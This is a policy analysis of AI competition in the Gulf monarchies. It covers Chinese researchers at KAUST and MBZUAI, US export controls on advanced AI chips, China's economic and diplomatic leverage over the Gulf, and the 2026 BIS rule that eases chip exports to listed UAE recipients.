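Few figures are public, and some are old. KAUST's come from a Financial Times article, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and Liu, 2023). MBZUAI (2023) listed its students by nationality. The faculty count comes from *Silicon Oasis*, by the pseudonymous writer Masa Rick, who used the university's staff directory in early 2025.

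| Group | Share from China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST students | 20% | 2023 | KAUST, in Kerr and colleagues |
| KAUST postdoctoral researchers | 34% | 2023 | KAUST, in Kerr and colleagues |
| KAUST faculty | 9% | 2023 | KAUST, in Kerr and colleagues |
| MBZUAI students | 17% (45 of 258) | May 2023 | MBZUAI |
| MBZUAI students | About 30% | Early 2025 | One admissions officer, quoted by Masa Rick |
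| MBZUAI faculty | 32% (25 of 77) | Early 2025 | Masa Rick |

In 2023 MBZUAI had as many Chinese students as Emirati ones, and only three Americans. The 30% figure for 2025 comes from a private remark, so it is weak evidence that the Chinese share has grown. MBZUAI (2026) reported more than 900 students and 140 faculty by August 2026. It said Emiratis were the largest group of new students but did not say how many were Chinese.

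The faculty have much stronger American links than the students. Of the 25 professors from mainland China, 14 earned doctorates at American universities, one of them jointly with Fudan University in Shanghai. Only one did a doctorate entirely in mainland China. The 25 include the university's president, Eric Xing, an American citizen and a professor at Carnegie Mellon. The count therefore shows where people come from, but it is a poor guide to their citizenship and does not indicate their loyalties.

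Leading American laboratories have a similar mix. MacroPolo, a US think tank, estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. The comparison with MBZUAI's faculty is rough because MacroPolo counted authors at a major conference, but a Chinese share of about a third is normal in this field.

Qatar leans more towards the United States. It hosts a Carnegie Mellon campus, and its computing research institute built part of its Arabic model, Fanar, on Google's open-weight Gemma.

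### AceGPT

In September 2023 Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at KAUST, launched the Arabic language model AceGPT with the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The team started from Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on Arabic text. They then tuned the chat version on more than 360,000 instruction samples, according to *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), and used feedback from another AI model to fit its answers to local culture. The later K2 Think started from a Chinese model instead.

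The Chinese partner had commercial plans for AceGPT. In *AceGPT*, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data offers the model to Chinese companies that are expanding into the Middle East and want their products to work in Arabic. The institute also claims that AceGPT clearly outperforms Jais, the Arabic model that Sahu, Jia and colleagues developed at MBZUAI, the Emirati company Inception and the American chip company Cerebras (*Jais and Jais-chat*, 2023).

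Within a month, people at KAUST told the Financial Times that Chinese ties could prevent the university from getting its next supercomputer, Shaheen III. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was due to supply the machine's Nvidia chips, but they had not yet arrived. One person said of colleagues who had complained to the leadership, "They don't want to upset the US government." A staff member said that Chinese universities provided cheaper interns and students, who did routine work such as testing the chips and sifting data.

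KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on Shaheen II, the university's supercomputer at the time. It did not mention Ibex, a smaller KAUST cluster with its own AI chips. KAUST staff were worried about losing access to future chips, but Kerr and colleagues did not report that the project had broken any US rule.

### What KAUST restricted

Tony Chan, KAUST's president in 2023, had signed deals with universities in Shenzhen and had just co-written an essay arguing that the United States should stop trying to hold China back. GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* reports that his successor, Edward Byrne, signalled in autumn 2024 that KAUST would cut its ties with China if they put its access to American chips at risk.

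KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024), issued that October, stopped well short of this. The rules covered Ibex and the part of Shaheen III that uses ordinary processors. Chinese organisations and nationals could use both if the export licence allowed it and they were not on the US government's screening list. The rules also banned military, intelligence and weapons work, and required outsiders to get a committee's approval to use Ibex's AI chips. The screening list includes the Entity List, so KAUST had to turn away Chinese universities on it, but not necessarily their former students.

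KAUST took ownership of Shaheen III's AI chips in October 2025, two years after its staff had voiced their fears. The 2,800 chips came with conditions set by BIS, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025). Users reach them through a virtual desktop. KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, warns that the university restricts access for anyone travelling in a D:5 country, a group that includes China. A Chinese doctoral student might therefore use the chips at KAUST but lose access during a trip home. The guide doesn't mention nationality, though the licence itself may be stricter.

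Orix, a cloud cluster that KAUST made available for a limited period in 2026, has tighter rules even though it has only 128 AI chips. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) requires applicants to accept that the university approves each user by name, logs what they do, and bars any project with outside collaborators, "whether formal or informal". This rules out a new AceGPT project with partners in Shenzhen, but also any project with Stanford, so KAUST is giving up some research partnerships with Americans to protect the American chips.

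### Which research ties US rules cover

If someone in the United States shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign national, even in conversation, BIS counts this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A similar rule applies abroad. If an engineer in Saudi Arabia shows a Chinese student unpublished design data for a controlled chip, BIS would regard this as a re-export to China, even though the data never leaves the campus. BIS goes by the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so the rule would not apply to Xing.

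American universities have to follow the same rule. Georgia Tech's *Export Review Process Manual* (2024), for example, tells staff to check for controls whenever research or teaching gives foreign nationals information or services.

Giving someone an ordinary supercomputer account is not a deemed export, because running a program on a chip does not reveal how to make the chip. When BIS extended its AI chip controls in October 2023, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement. Research results that scientists are free to publish are also generally exempt. KAUST's *Development Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025) checks whether research qualifies by asking applicants if a sponsor has restricted publication or excluded any nationality. It also asks for each investigator's citizenship.

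The exemption for open research does not cover hardware, so BIS can use a supercomputer's licence to control who has an account and which joint projects may run on it. A joint training run is probably more valuable to a Chinese partner than an account, because the partner can take home the finished model.

Recruitment is much harder to control. A researcher who trains large models in Abu Dhabi learns things that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed. If a laboratory in Beijing later hires her, she can use her general skills there without breaking US export rules, as long as she does not pass on controlled technology. Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted by DW, suggested in 2025 that China might benefit from the Gulf's AI boom without getting the chips, by sending people to work there and learn.

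### The security case against MBZUAI

In Congress, debate about Abu Dhabi has centred on G42. In *Microsoft G42 AI Partnership Explained* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP accused the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, of links to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that support China's military. Xiao is also a trustee of MBZUAI. In *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing*, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, two committee chairmen asked to see intelligence assessments before Microsoft's partnership with G42 went further. House Republicans have also criticised American universities, and in September 2024 they counted nearly 9,000 papers with co-authors in China and funding from American defence or intelligence agencies.

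The most detailed case against MBZUAI itself came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists*, Yu (2024) found that MBZUAI researchers had written papers with researchers at all of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities on the US Entity List that China's defence industry authority oversees. MBZUAI researchers had also worked with scientists at Chinese military institutions, and researchers had moved in both directions between MBZUAI and the Seven Sons.

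Yu counted at least 167 journal articles that one MBZUAI professor wrote with co-authors in China, including 31 (19%) with co-authors at military-linked universities. She gave no count for the whole university, so her figures don't measure how much of its research involves China.

Her list of examples does help in judging the risk. It contains 22 papers written with the Seven Sons, at least 17 of them with Chinese funding, on subjects such as password security, drone networks and recognising objects in images. Some of this work could clearly be useful to an army. But one paper also had co-authors at Google and the University of California, and another had a co-author at Microsoft, so if joint papers are evidence of a leak, American companies are part of it too.

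Yu called it "plausible" that MBZUAI's Nvidia A100 chips were helping the Chinese military, but she did not identify any military work run on them. Several of the papers appear to have needed little computing power.

### The replies

In *Letter to Peter Mattis* (Xing, 2024), MBZUAI's president responded to an earlier Jamestown article. He said the university had bought its chips legally, published its work openly and gave students the same kind of access that foreign students have in the United States. He called the criticism "guilt-by-association".

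The comparison with American universities is fair for access to chips but weaker for admissions. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students with ties to universities that support China's military. Yu names a graduate of the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, who went on to do a doctorate at MBZUAI.

Open publication is a good response to the worry about secret results, because researchers at a laboratory in Harbin can read a published paper whether or not they helped write it. But it does not address Chorzempa's point about what people learn on the job.

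Excluding Chinese researchers would also deprive MBZUAI of about a third of its faculty and KAUST of a third of its postdoctoral researchers, based on the figures above. Masa Rick argues that MBZUAI attracts US-trained Chinese scientists partly because they face suspicion in the United States. If the Gulf also turned them away, some would presumably go to laboratories in China, which would be worse for Washington than having them in Abu Dhabi. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing warned that suspicion could unfairly target people for their ethnicity or national origin, and called instead for clear rules on partnerships and safeguards against unauthorised transfers.

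### Partnerships in 2025 and 2026

MBZUAI has strengthened its American ties. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures, was a trustee in 2023. By early 2025 he had left the board, and Lisa Su, the head of the American chip company AMD, was a member. The university has also opened a research laboratory in Silicon Valley, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*.

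KAUST has been expanding its compliance staff. Its *Export Compliance Coordinator* (2026), a job advertisement from April, describes a post that includes keeping records of user screening and supporting audits, and that covers systems including Shaheen III. But Saudi universities do not all take the same approach. King Saud University agreed to open its AI centre with SenseTime's Saudi venture a month after KAUST took ownership of its chips.

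MBZUAI has moved towards American partners without turning Chinese researchers away. In November 2025, Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* reported that the university was welcoming Chinese students and scholars while Washington considered new restrictions on them.

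## What can China offer the Gulf monarchies or withhold from them?

China is the Gulf states' largest trading partner, their main source of solar panels and batteries, and the biggest buyer of Iranian oil. Beijing could try to use any of these to reward or punish a Gulf government for its choices on technology. Most of the punishments would be expensive for China, though, and it has been reluctant to put pressure on Iran, which is the favour Gulf rulers want most.

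### Oil and gas

The Gulf states supply roughly a third of China's imported crude oil, according to *China and the Gulf states beyond the Iran war* (Meiton and Jerdén, 2026). They also supply about 30% of China's imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG). China imported 11.6 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, so it bought nearly 4 million a day from the Gulf.

A Chinese boycott of one producer would hurt less than these figures suggest, because other countries would buy the oil. Suppose China stopped buying 1 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia. If the Saudis sold that oil to India and Japan at a discount of $3 a barrel, they would lose about $1.1 billion a year. China would lose the same amount if it had to pay $3 more for each replacement barrel. The Saudis would suffer badly only if nobody else wanted the oil, in which case they would lose more than $25 billion a year at $70 a barrel.

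The 2026 war showed how China copes without much of the region's oil. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil is shipped. In the first nine months of the year, China bought 809 million barrels from the Middle East and North Africa, 38.6% less than a year earlier, according to Alhurra's *China Buys Far Less Middle Eastern Oil, as Exports Hold Steady* (2026). Brazil overtook Saudi Arabia as China's second-largest supplier, after Russia, but its extra sales replaced only about 80 million of the roughly 500 million barrels lost. China drew heavily on its stockpile to help cover the rest.

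China then went back to its old suppliers. It bought 143.6 million barrels from the region in October, more than four times as much as in June, according to Alhurra's *واردات الصين النفطية من الشرق الأوسط تقفز إلى الذروة في 2026* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s October Crude Oil Imports Rise to Highest Level Since March* (2026) puts China's total crude imports that month at 9.88 million barrels a day. By these figures, the region supplied about 47% of the total, close to the usual half.

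So China can manage for months with much less Gulf oil, which makes a boycott more believable than it was before the war. But it would have to draw down its emergency reserve over something like a cloud contract, and I doubt any Chinese government would think this worthwhile.

China would find it even harder to use its gas purchases as a threat. Its state companies Sinopec and CNPC have each signed 27-year contracts to buy Qatari LNG and taken small stakes in the project that will produce it, so a boycott would hurt their own investment.

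### Trade, construction and investment

Trade between China and the Gulf states grew from $10 billion in 2000 to about $288 billion in 2024, according to the Chinese figures that Meiton and Jerdén use. Semafor's *US war on Iran elevates China's role in the Gulf* reports, citing the think tank Asia House, that this trade overtook the Gulf's trade with the West in 2024. Asia House counted $257 billion with China and $256 billion with the European Union, Britain and the United States combined.

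China appears to have less to lose from a trade dispute, because the Gulf states accounted for less than 5% of its roughly $6.2 trillion in goods trade in 2024. But Chinese factories make more than their home market can absorb, so they need foreign customers. During the first nine months of 2026, China's imports from 23 countries in the Middle East and North Africa fell by 27%, while its exports to them fell by only 1.4%. Its trade surplus with those countries rose from about $60 billion to $99 billion, according to Alhurra.

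Gulf governments are more likely to complain that China sells them too much than too little. Meiton and Jerdén point out that Chinese imports increasingly compete with the industries the Gulf is trying to build. A Saudi official in charge of a new steel or chemicals plant might welcome a cut in Chinese exports.

Chinese construction companies are useful to the Gulf because they work quickly and bid low. China Railway Construction Corporation, for example, helped build Qatar's Lusail Stadium for the 2022 World Cup. If Beijing told such a company to abandon a half-finished railway, the delay would hurt the Gulf state, but the company would lose its payments and probably any chance of another Gulf contract. South Korean, Indian and Turkish companies would gladly take over the work.

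These projects also expose China to losses. ISPSW (2026), a German security policy institute, reports that attackers hit a Kuwaiti port project with Chinese involvement, and that the war also affected Chinese industrial parks at Khalifa Port in the UAE and Duqm in Oman.

Investment gives China only modest influence because the Gulf states have plenty of capital of their own. Chinese companies have been investing more in Saudi Arabia, but Gulf companies also invest in China. In 2023 Aramco paid about $3.4 billion for 10% of Rongsheng Petrochemical, a Chinese refiner. Beijing could block similar purchases or put pressure on a Gulf fund that already owns Chinese assets, but this would make it harder to attract Gulf money when many Western investors have become wary of China.

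### Batteries, solar panels and rare earths

The Gulf's AI plans need a lot of electricity, and Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries. In January 2025 the Abu Dhabi energy company Masdar announced a $6 billion project to supply 1 gigawatt of solar power around the clock, enough for a very large data centre. It chose panels from JA Solar and Jinko and batteries from CATL, all Chinese companies. The batteries will hold 19 gigawatt-hours, which could supply the full gigawatt for 19 hours.

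If China stopped selling these products, it would delay new projects of this kind, but panels and batteries already installed would keep working, and Gulf states could burn more gas in the meantime. Chinese panel makers would lose some of their best customers, and they have already been losing money because they can make far more panels than the world buys.

China has more leverage with rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. After it began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks. These licences are the closest thing China has to American control over advanced chips, because officials can approve one buyer and refuse another.

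But the Gulf has few factories that use raw rare earths. It imports them inside finished cars, wind turbines and servers, so a Chinese export ban would mostly affect it through shortages in other countries. Gulf governments may become more exposed as they build up manufacturing. Saudi Arabia is trying to prepare for this, and its state mining company, Maaden, agreed in November 2025 to plan a rare-earth refinery with the American company MP Materials and the US defence department.

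### Updates, spare parts and arms

Beijing could do the most immediate damage through equipment already installed, including Huawei's in all six countries' mobile networks. If Huawei stopped sending updates and spare parts to a Gulf operator, customers would notice nothing at first, but over the following months engineers would have no fixes for new security flaws and would run short of replacement parts. A city's cameras and command centre could deteriorate in the same way.

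Beijing could probably make this threat work only once. Every other country with a Huawei network would see what had happened, and Washington would have strong evidence for its warnings about Chinese suppliers. China would risk Huawei's business across Asia, Africa and Latin America to punish one customer.

China has sold weapons to Gulf monarchies when the United States refused to. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese ballistic missiles in the 1980s, and both it and the UAE later bought Chinese armed drones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that Chinese companies could get another opportunity if Washington used its own arms sales to press Gulf governments on human rights.

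The Gulf's main military need since February has been to stop Iranian missiles and drones, and it relies heavily on American interceptors, radars and warning systems to do so. A Chinese air-defence system would be hard to connect to this equipment, and Washington would object to any attempt. China isn't offering to defend the Gulf either. Carnegie Endowment cites research showing that most Chinese foreign policy experts oppose any military commitment in the Middle East. NUS Middle East Institute's *Before the Current Middle East Tensions* adds that China has little ability to send forces so far from home. Because China supplies few of the Gulf's weapons and doesn't protect it, China has little military support to withhold.

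### Influence on Iran

China's most valuable asset in the Gulf now is its relationship with Tehran. China bought more than 80% of the oil that Iran exported by sea in 2025, about 1.4 million barrels a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Beijing pushes Tehran to help stop Houthi attacks following appeal from Saudis* (2026). China also hosted the final talks in March 2023, at which Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed to restore relations.

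The Gulf states got very little from their relationship with China when Iran attacked them. China quickly condemned the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, as Ghanem (2026) reported in The National, but it was much milder about Iran's strikes on the Gulf states. Tugendhat (2026) notes in *China's Middle East Ties Go Far Beyond Iran* that Chinese officials said only that others should respect the Gulf states' territorial integrity.

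On 11 March 2026 the UN Security Council adopted a resolution, proposed by Bahrain, that condemned Iran's "egregious attacks". It had 135 co-sponsors, according to *The Real Victor* (Daniele, 2026). China abstained rather than veto the resolution, which was a small concession to the Gulf, but Gulf governments had hoped for more. *The Gulf's China Problem* (Alsudairi, Ghiselli and Glasserman, 2026) says that Saudi Arabia was especially concerned, because it regarded China as the guarantor of its reconciliation with Iran and felt that China should come to its defence.

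Riyadh asked China for help again in September, after the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, had advanced along the Red Sea coast and threatened the other main route for Saudi oil. Three Iranian sources told Reuters that China had privately asked Tehran to help restrain the Houthis. The Jerusalem Post, which carried the report, says that Chinese officials made no explicit threat and gave no sign that they would use economic pressure. Tehran answered that peace in the region depended on an end to the war against Iran. Two of the sources said China's interests were one consideration among many.

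Analysts give several reasons for this restraint. Mogielnicki (2026), in *China's Cautious but Steady Advance in the Gulf*, argues that the region is too far from China to be a top priority, and that Beijing won't spend much political capital on conflicts with no easy solution. He distinguishes between pushing Iran to negotiate, which China might do, and demanding a particular result. Making a serious threat against Iran would also hurt China, which got about 12% of its crude imports from Iran in 2025 and buys that oil cheaply because of sanctions.

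Meiton and Jerdén's explanation is less flattering. They argue that China can look after itself by drawing on its oil reserves, arranging passage for its own ships and otherwise letting the US Navy protect the sea lanes. Some evidence supports this. By late March the Chinese shipping company Cosco was taking Gulf bookings again, and some Chinese-owned ships were passing through Hormuz along a route that Iran proposed for "non-hostile" vessels, according to Asia Society's *China 5* (2026). China's influence in Tehran had helped Chinese shipowners before it did much for Saudi Arabia.

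### What the war did to China's standing

The war made Gulf governments want more from China, but it did not make them trust China to protect them. By late July they were looking to Beijing rather than Washington to persuade Iran to reopen the shipping routes, according to Ynetnews' *As US power wanes, Gulf States turn to China* (2026), which carried another Reuters report. They were frustrated with a war the United States had started, which had cut off their exports. They also knew that a long war might suit China because it would keep the Americans under pressure.

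NUS Middle East Institute's *The Gulf's China Conundrum* explains that China also saw an opportunity in the Iran war, because Iran's early attacks on American bases could convince the Gulf states that the United States isn't a reliable partner. But Gulf rulers who lose faith in the United States won't necessarily trust China more. Chatham House's *China will benefit from the Iran war* (2026) expects China to help shape a new regional order but not to replace the United States as the Gulf's protector, and Meiton and Jerdén largely agree.

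Of the Gulf monarchies, Saudi Arabia has courted China most visibly. Its foreign minister travelled to Beijing around the start of July, two weeks after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that failed to bring a lasting peace. Al-Monitor's *Saudi FM goes to China amid Trump-MBS friction* (2026) presents the trip as a clear sign of hedging. The trip came amid friction between President Trump and the Saudi crown prince, so Riyadh may also have wanted Washington to notice.

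### The diplomatic opening of autumn 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, but Mogielnicki saw no important breakthrough for the Middle East in the days that followed. The US midterm elections in early November added to the uncertainty about US policy on Iran. Al-Monitor's *Gulf states step up China diplomacy as Trump’s lame-duck session nears* (2026) describes Oman and Saudi Arabia as deepening their contacts with Beijing at that point.

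On 2 November the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met separately in Beijing with a senior Iranian security official and Saudi Arabia's national security adviser. He told both that the parties should seek political solutions and not take up arms again, according to Al-Monitor's *China's Wang urges Middle East dialogue in meetings with Iranian, Saudi officials* (2026). Xi received Oman's Sultan Haitham the same day. Carroll (2026) notes in *China seizes on diplomatic opening in Middle East* that this was the first visit to China by an Omani sultan since the two countries established relations in 1978.

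China's special envoy, Zhai Jun, then left for Iran, Oman and Saudi Arabia. Beijing said he would encourage dialogue and ease tensions. After he visited Tehran, the speaker of Iran's parliament wrote that China would help end the state of "neither war nor peace". It was unclear whether the Iranian and Saudi officials had spoken to each other in Beijing. Carroll thinks China's closeness to Tehran and its interests across the Gulf may limit what it can achieve.

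China took little risk in any of this. It invited people, passed messages and asked for calm, which it can do without threatening anyone's oil sales. Gulf governments still have reason to value China, because it is one of the few powers Tehran listens to. This probably affects technology as well, since a Saudi leader who may need Beijing's help with the next missile crisis has good reason not to announce a ban on Huawei, even if he quietly keeps the company out of his AI data centres.

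### Digital promises and the free-trade talks

China and the Arab states have been signing digital declarations since 2021. None of those in the table is legally binding or has a published budget for AI or digital projects in the Gulf.

| Date | Agreement or meeting | What it promised on data, technology or AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | China–Arab League initiative on data security | Suppliers should not build in back doors; governments should not take data held in another country without its permission | No system for inspecting suppliers |
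| December 2022 | China–Gulf and China–Arab summits, Riyadh | Cloud and big-data centres, work on 5G and 6G, ten digital economy projects with the Gulf | Some Chinese clouds opened; the ten projects are hard to trace |
| May 2024 | China–Arab ministerial conference, Beijing | Ten joint laboratories, in fields including AI | Unclear |
| May 2025 | ASEAN–GCC–China summit, Kuala Lumpur | Cooperation on the digital economy and AI | Too general to check |
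| June 2026 | Second China–Arab summit, Beijing | None yet | Postponed |

The 2021 initiative is the most relevant to Gulf worries about Chinese equipment because it addresses back doors. It is closely based on a global proposal that China published in 2020, when the United States was urging other countries to drop Huawei. A Gulf regulator can quote the initiative to a Chinese supplier, but it gives the regulator no right to inspect anything and doesn't change the Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services.

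Xi attended two summits in Riyadh in December 2022, one with the Gulf states and one with the whole Arab League. Most of the money that accompanied his visit was in separate agreements with companies and ministries, including a Saudi memorandum with Huawei on cloud computing. Huawei opened its Riyadh cloud region nine months later. The region is the clearest case of a digital promise becoming a working facility, although Huawei wanted Saudi customers anyway and might well have built it without a summit.

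China got political support in return. The declaration from the wider meeting affirmed that Taiwan is part of China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh Declaration Affirms Taiwan an Integral Part of China*. The Gulf states gave up almost nothing by affirming this, since they already recognised Beijing.

In May 2024 Xi told Arab ministers that China would set up "five cooperation frameworks" and host a second summit with the Arab states in 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 10th Ministerial Conference* (2024). The ministers also adopted an execution plan for 2024 to 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, Arab states adopt series of outcome documents* (2024), and that plan is about to expire.

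The second summit should have renewed these promises. In May, Zubeidi reported in Jordan Daily that China had postponed the meeting, due in Beijing in mid-June, because of regional instability. China's ambassador to Jordan said that conditions were "not yet mature" and that most Arab states were busy with their own affairs, according to The Jordan Times' *China-Arab Cooperation Forum postponed over regional circumstances* (2026). He denied that the postponement was connected to Trump's visit to Beijing that week. A separate China-Gulf summit was planned for Riyadh in 2026, but Ynetnews described it as still unconfirmed at the end of July.

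A free-trade agreement would be different, because both sides would have to carry it out. China and the GCC have been discussing one since 2004. When the GCC's secretary-general and China's trade negotiator met in Doha on 25 October 2026, they still spoke of the need to overcome "all obstacles" before a signing, according to Al-Madina's *البديوي يستعرض مع لي تشينغانغ آفاق علاقات التعاون بين مجلس التعاون والصين* (2026). Britain began its own talks with the GCC in 2022 and had finished them by October 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf, UK Officials Press for Action on Free Trade Deal* (2026) reports.

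Cheap Chinese chemicals and metals threaten Gulf factories more than British goods do. The six states also want different things. NUS Middle East Institute's *The Gulf Is Not What It Was* argues that the Gulf is less unified than when China's approach to the region took shape, and the UAE prefers to make trade deals on its own. Trade has still grown after 22 years without an agreement, so neither side has had much reason to hurry.

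### Has China punished a Gulf state over technology?

The best-known cases of Chinese economic punishment, several of them about technology, all involve countries outside the Gulf. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, and the following year the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a major Chinese 5G contract fell from about 11% to about 2%. Australia's ban on Huawei was on a list of 14 complaints that Chinese diplomats gave to reporters in 2020, the year China restricted Australian barley, wine and coal. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China responded in early October by blocking exports of the company's chips.

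Chinese companies have kept doing business in the Gulf even after Gulf companies gave China some reason for annoyance. G42 said it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and Humain promised not to buy from Huawei. According to Mogielnicki, Tencent Cloud and ByteDance's subsidiary BytePlus later secured projects and operating licences around a Saudi technology conference in 2026.

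China's need for Gulf energy may help explain why it hasn't started a quarrel with the Gulf monarchies, but it can't be the whole explanation. China also needed Australian iron ore when it quarreled with Australia, and it kept buying the ore but restricted products that it could buy elsewhere. It could likewise keep buying Saudi crude while finding reasons to restrict Saudi plastics.

The Gulf states may also have avoided the kind of insult that China punishes. Sweden's regulator named Huawei in a public, nationwide ban. In the Gulf, two state-backed companies changed their purchasing and investments, while telecom operators kept buying from Huawei and governments kept supporting Beijing on Taiwan. China could treat the companies' changes as business decisions made under American pressure, so it did not need to respond.

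Alternatively, Beijing may be patient. Chinese companies still expect to sell cloud services, AI models, cars and phone networks in the Gulf, and publicly punishing Gulf states would push those customers towards American suppliers. This fits Mogielnicki's account, in which China puts economics first and works around the region's conflicts.

China may also have shown its displeasure quietly, by delaying a permit, cancelling a visit or offering a less generous loan. Gulf governments and Chinese companies publish so little about their dealings that outsiders might never know.

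The second explanation seems strongest because it accounts for both the punishment of Sweden and the continued business with Saudi Arabia. It would be tested if a Gulf government publicly ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei. A mild Chinese response would suggest that energy or patience matters more. If China responded sharply, it would probably target chemicals, investments or equipment support, but not oil shipments.

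## What can the United States offer the Gulf monarchies or withhold from them?

The United States can help or harm the Gulf monarchies more than China can. It decides who may buy the best AI chips, and its companies run many of the data centres that house them. It also supplies much of the Gulf's missile defence and chooses who joins its technology coalitions. American pressure has worked best when a Gulf state had no other supplier and Washington asked for something narrow. It worked less well in 2021, when the UAE wanted American F-35s but could buy French fighters instead.

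### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The UAE's move from country group D:4 to A:5 on 10 July 2026 would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips there. But BIS kept the requirement for all except listed recipients by naming the UAE in the rule. A private bank in Dubai therefore still needs a licence, just as a bank in Kuwait does.

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a standing permission to ship certain sensitive goods without individual licences if the parties meet conditions and keep records. The Federal Register text of the rule treats recipients in the UAE as follows:

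| Recipient | Chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | None |
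| Everyone else | No | No | None |

The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grant recipients. The defence ministry can therefore receive chips without a licence, but Abu Dhabi's state oil company cannot. American companies outside the eight, such as Anthropic, also need a licence unless they are added to the list.

The ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and every end user must be on the list, but the purchaser does not have to be. For example, a Sharjah building contractor could order servers for a Microsoft data centre but could not keep any for itself. Anyone on the list is still subject to the separate US rules against banned users and uses.

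The Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception covers some military goods, commercial space equipment, and technology for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. American cloud companies can use it to import thermal cameras to guard their data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lifted some limits on American help for Emirati missile and drone programmes by taking the UAE out of Country Group D:4.

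BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### G42's deadline and MGX's promise

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the two must apply for approval again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note, mistakenly adds the 270 days a second time, which would give the companies until January 2028.

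Morgan Lewis points out that BIS didn't define "US company". G42 might register in Delaware, move its headquarters or sell a majority stake to Americans, as it has discussed doing. Only the sale would clearly change who controls it. The binding text doesn't mention becoming a US company, so even if G42 became one, BIS would apparently still have to issue a notice.

If the companies reapply, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which normally take part in licence reviews. If the commerce secretary refuses, the companies will need licences for new chips, but the rule does not require them to give up those they already have.

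BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers, but it left this out of the rule's binding text. MGX has no exemption, so its suppliers still have to apply each time, and BIS could change its mind without amending the rule.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no list of exempt recipients, so exporters need a licence to send advanced chips even to the Saudi and Qatari governments. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the model if Washington eases controls for other Gulf states.

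According to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock 2026), the November 2025 approval covered up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered less than 6% of its plan. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a further project with about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would use about 109 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the capacity of the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster that G42 is developing in Abu Dhabi. Both companies would need many more chips for their plans.

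The UAE's advantage is therefore partly speed. If Microsoft needs another 10,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, it can order them, while Humain's supplier has to apply and wait before shipping the same number to Riyadh. American officials can use the wait to ask for something. A Saudi company may still get every chip it wants, but it has to be on good terms with Washington each time it needs more.

### American companies as gatekeepers

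Washington can also control chips in the Gulf through hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. If Microsoft rents a building in Abu Dhabi from a local company and fills it with its own servers, Microsoft's staff control the passwords and customer accounts. Microsoft must also obey American court orders. If the US government forbids service to a customer, Microsoft can cut that customer off within minutes without the landlord's help.

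The US government has less direct control over the same servers if a Gulf company owns and runs them. It can write conditions into a licence, ask for inspections or refuse further chips, but the Gulf company has to close a customer's account. If an American company owns the servers, the US government can order it to close the account instead of negotiating with a foreign government.

Under the arrangements announced in May 2025, G42 builds Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

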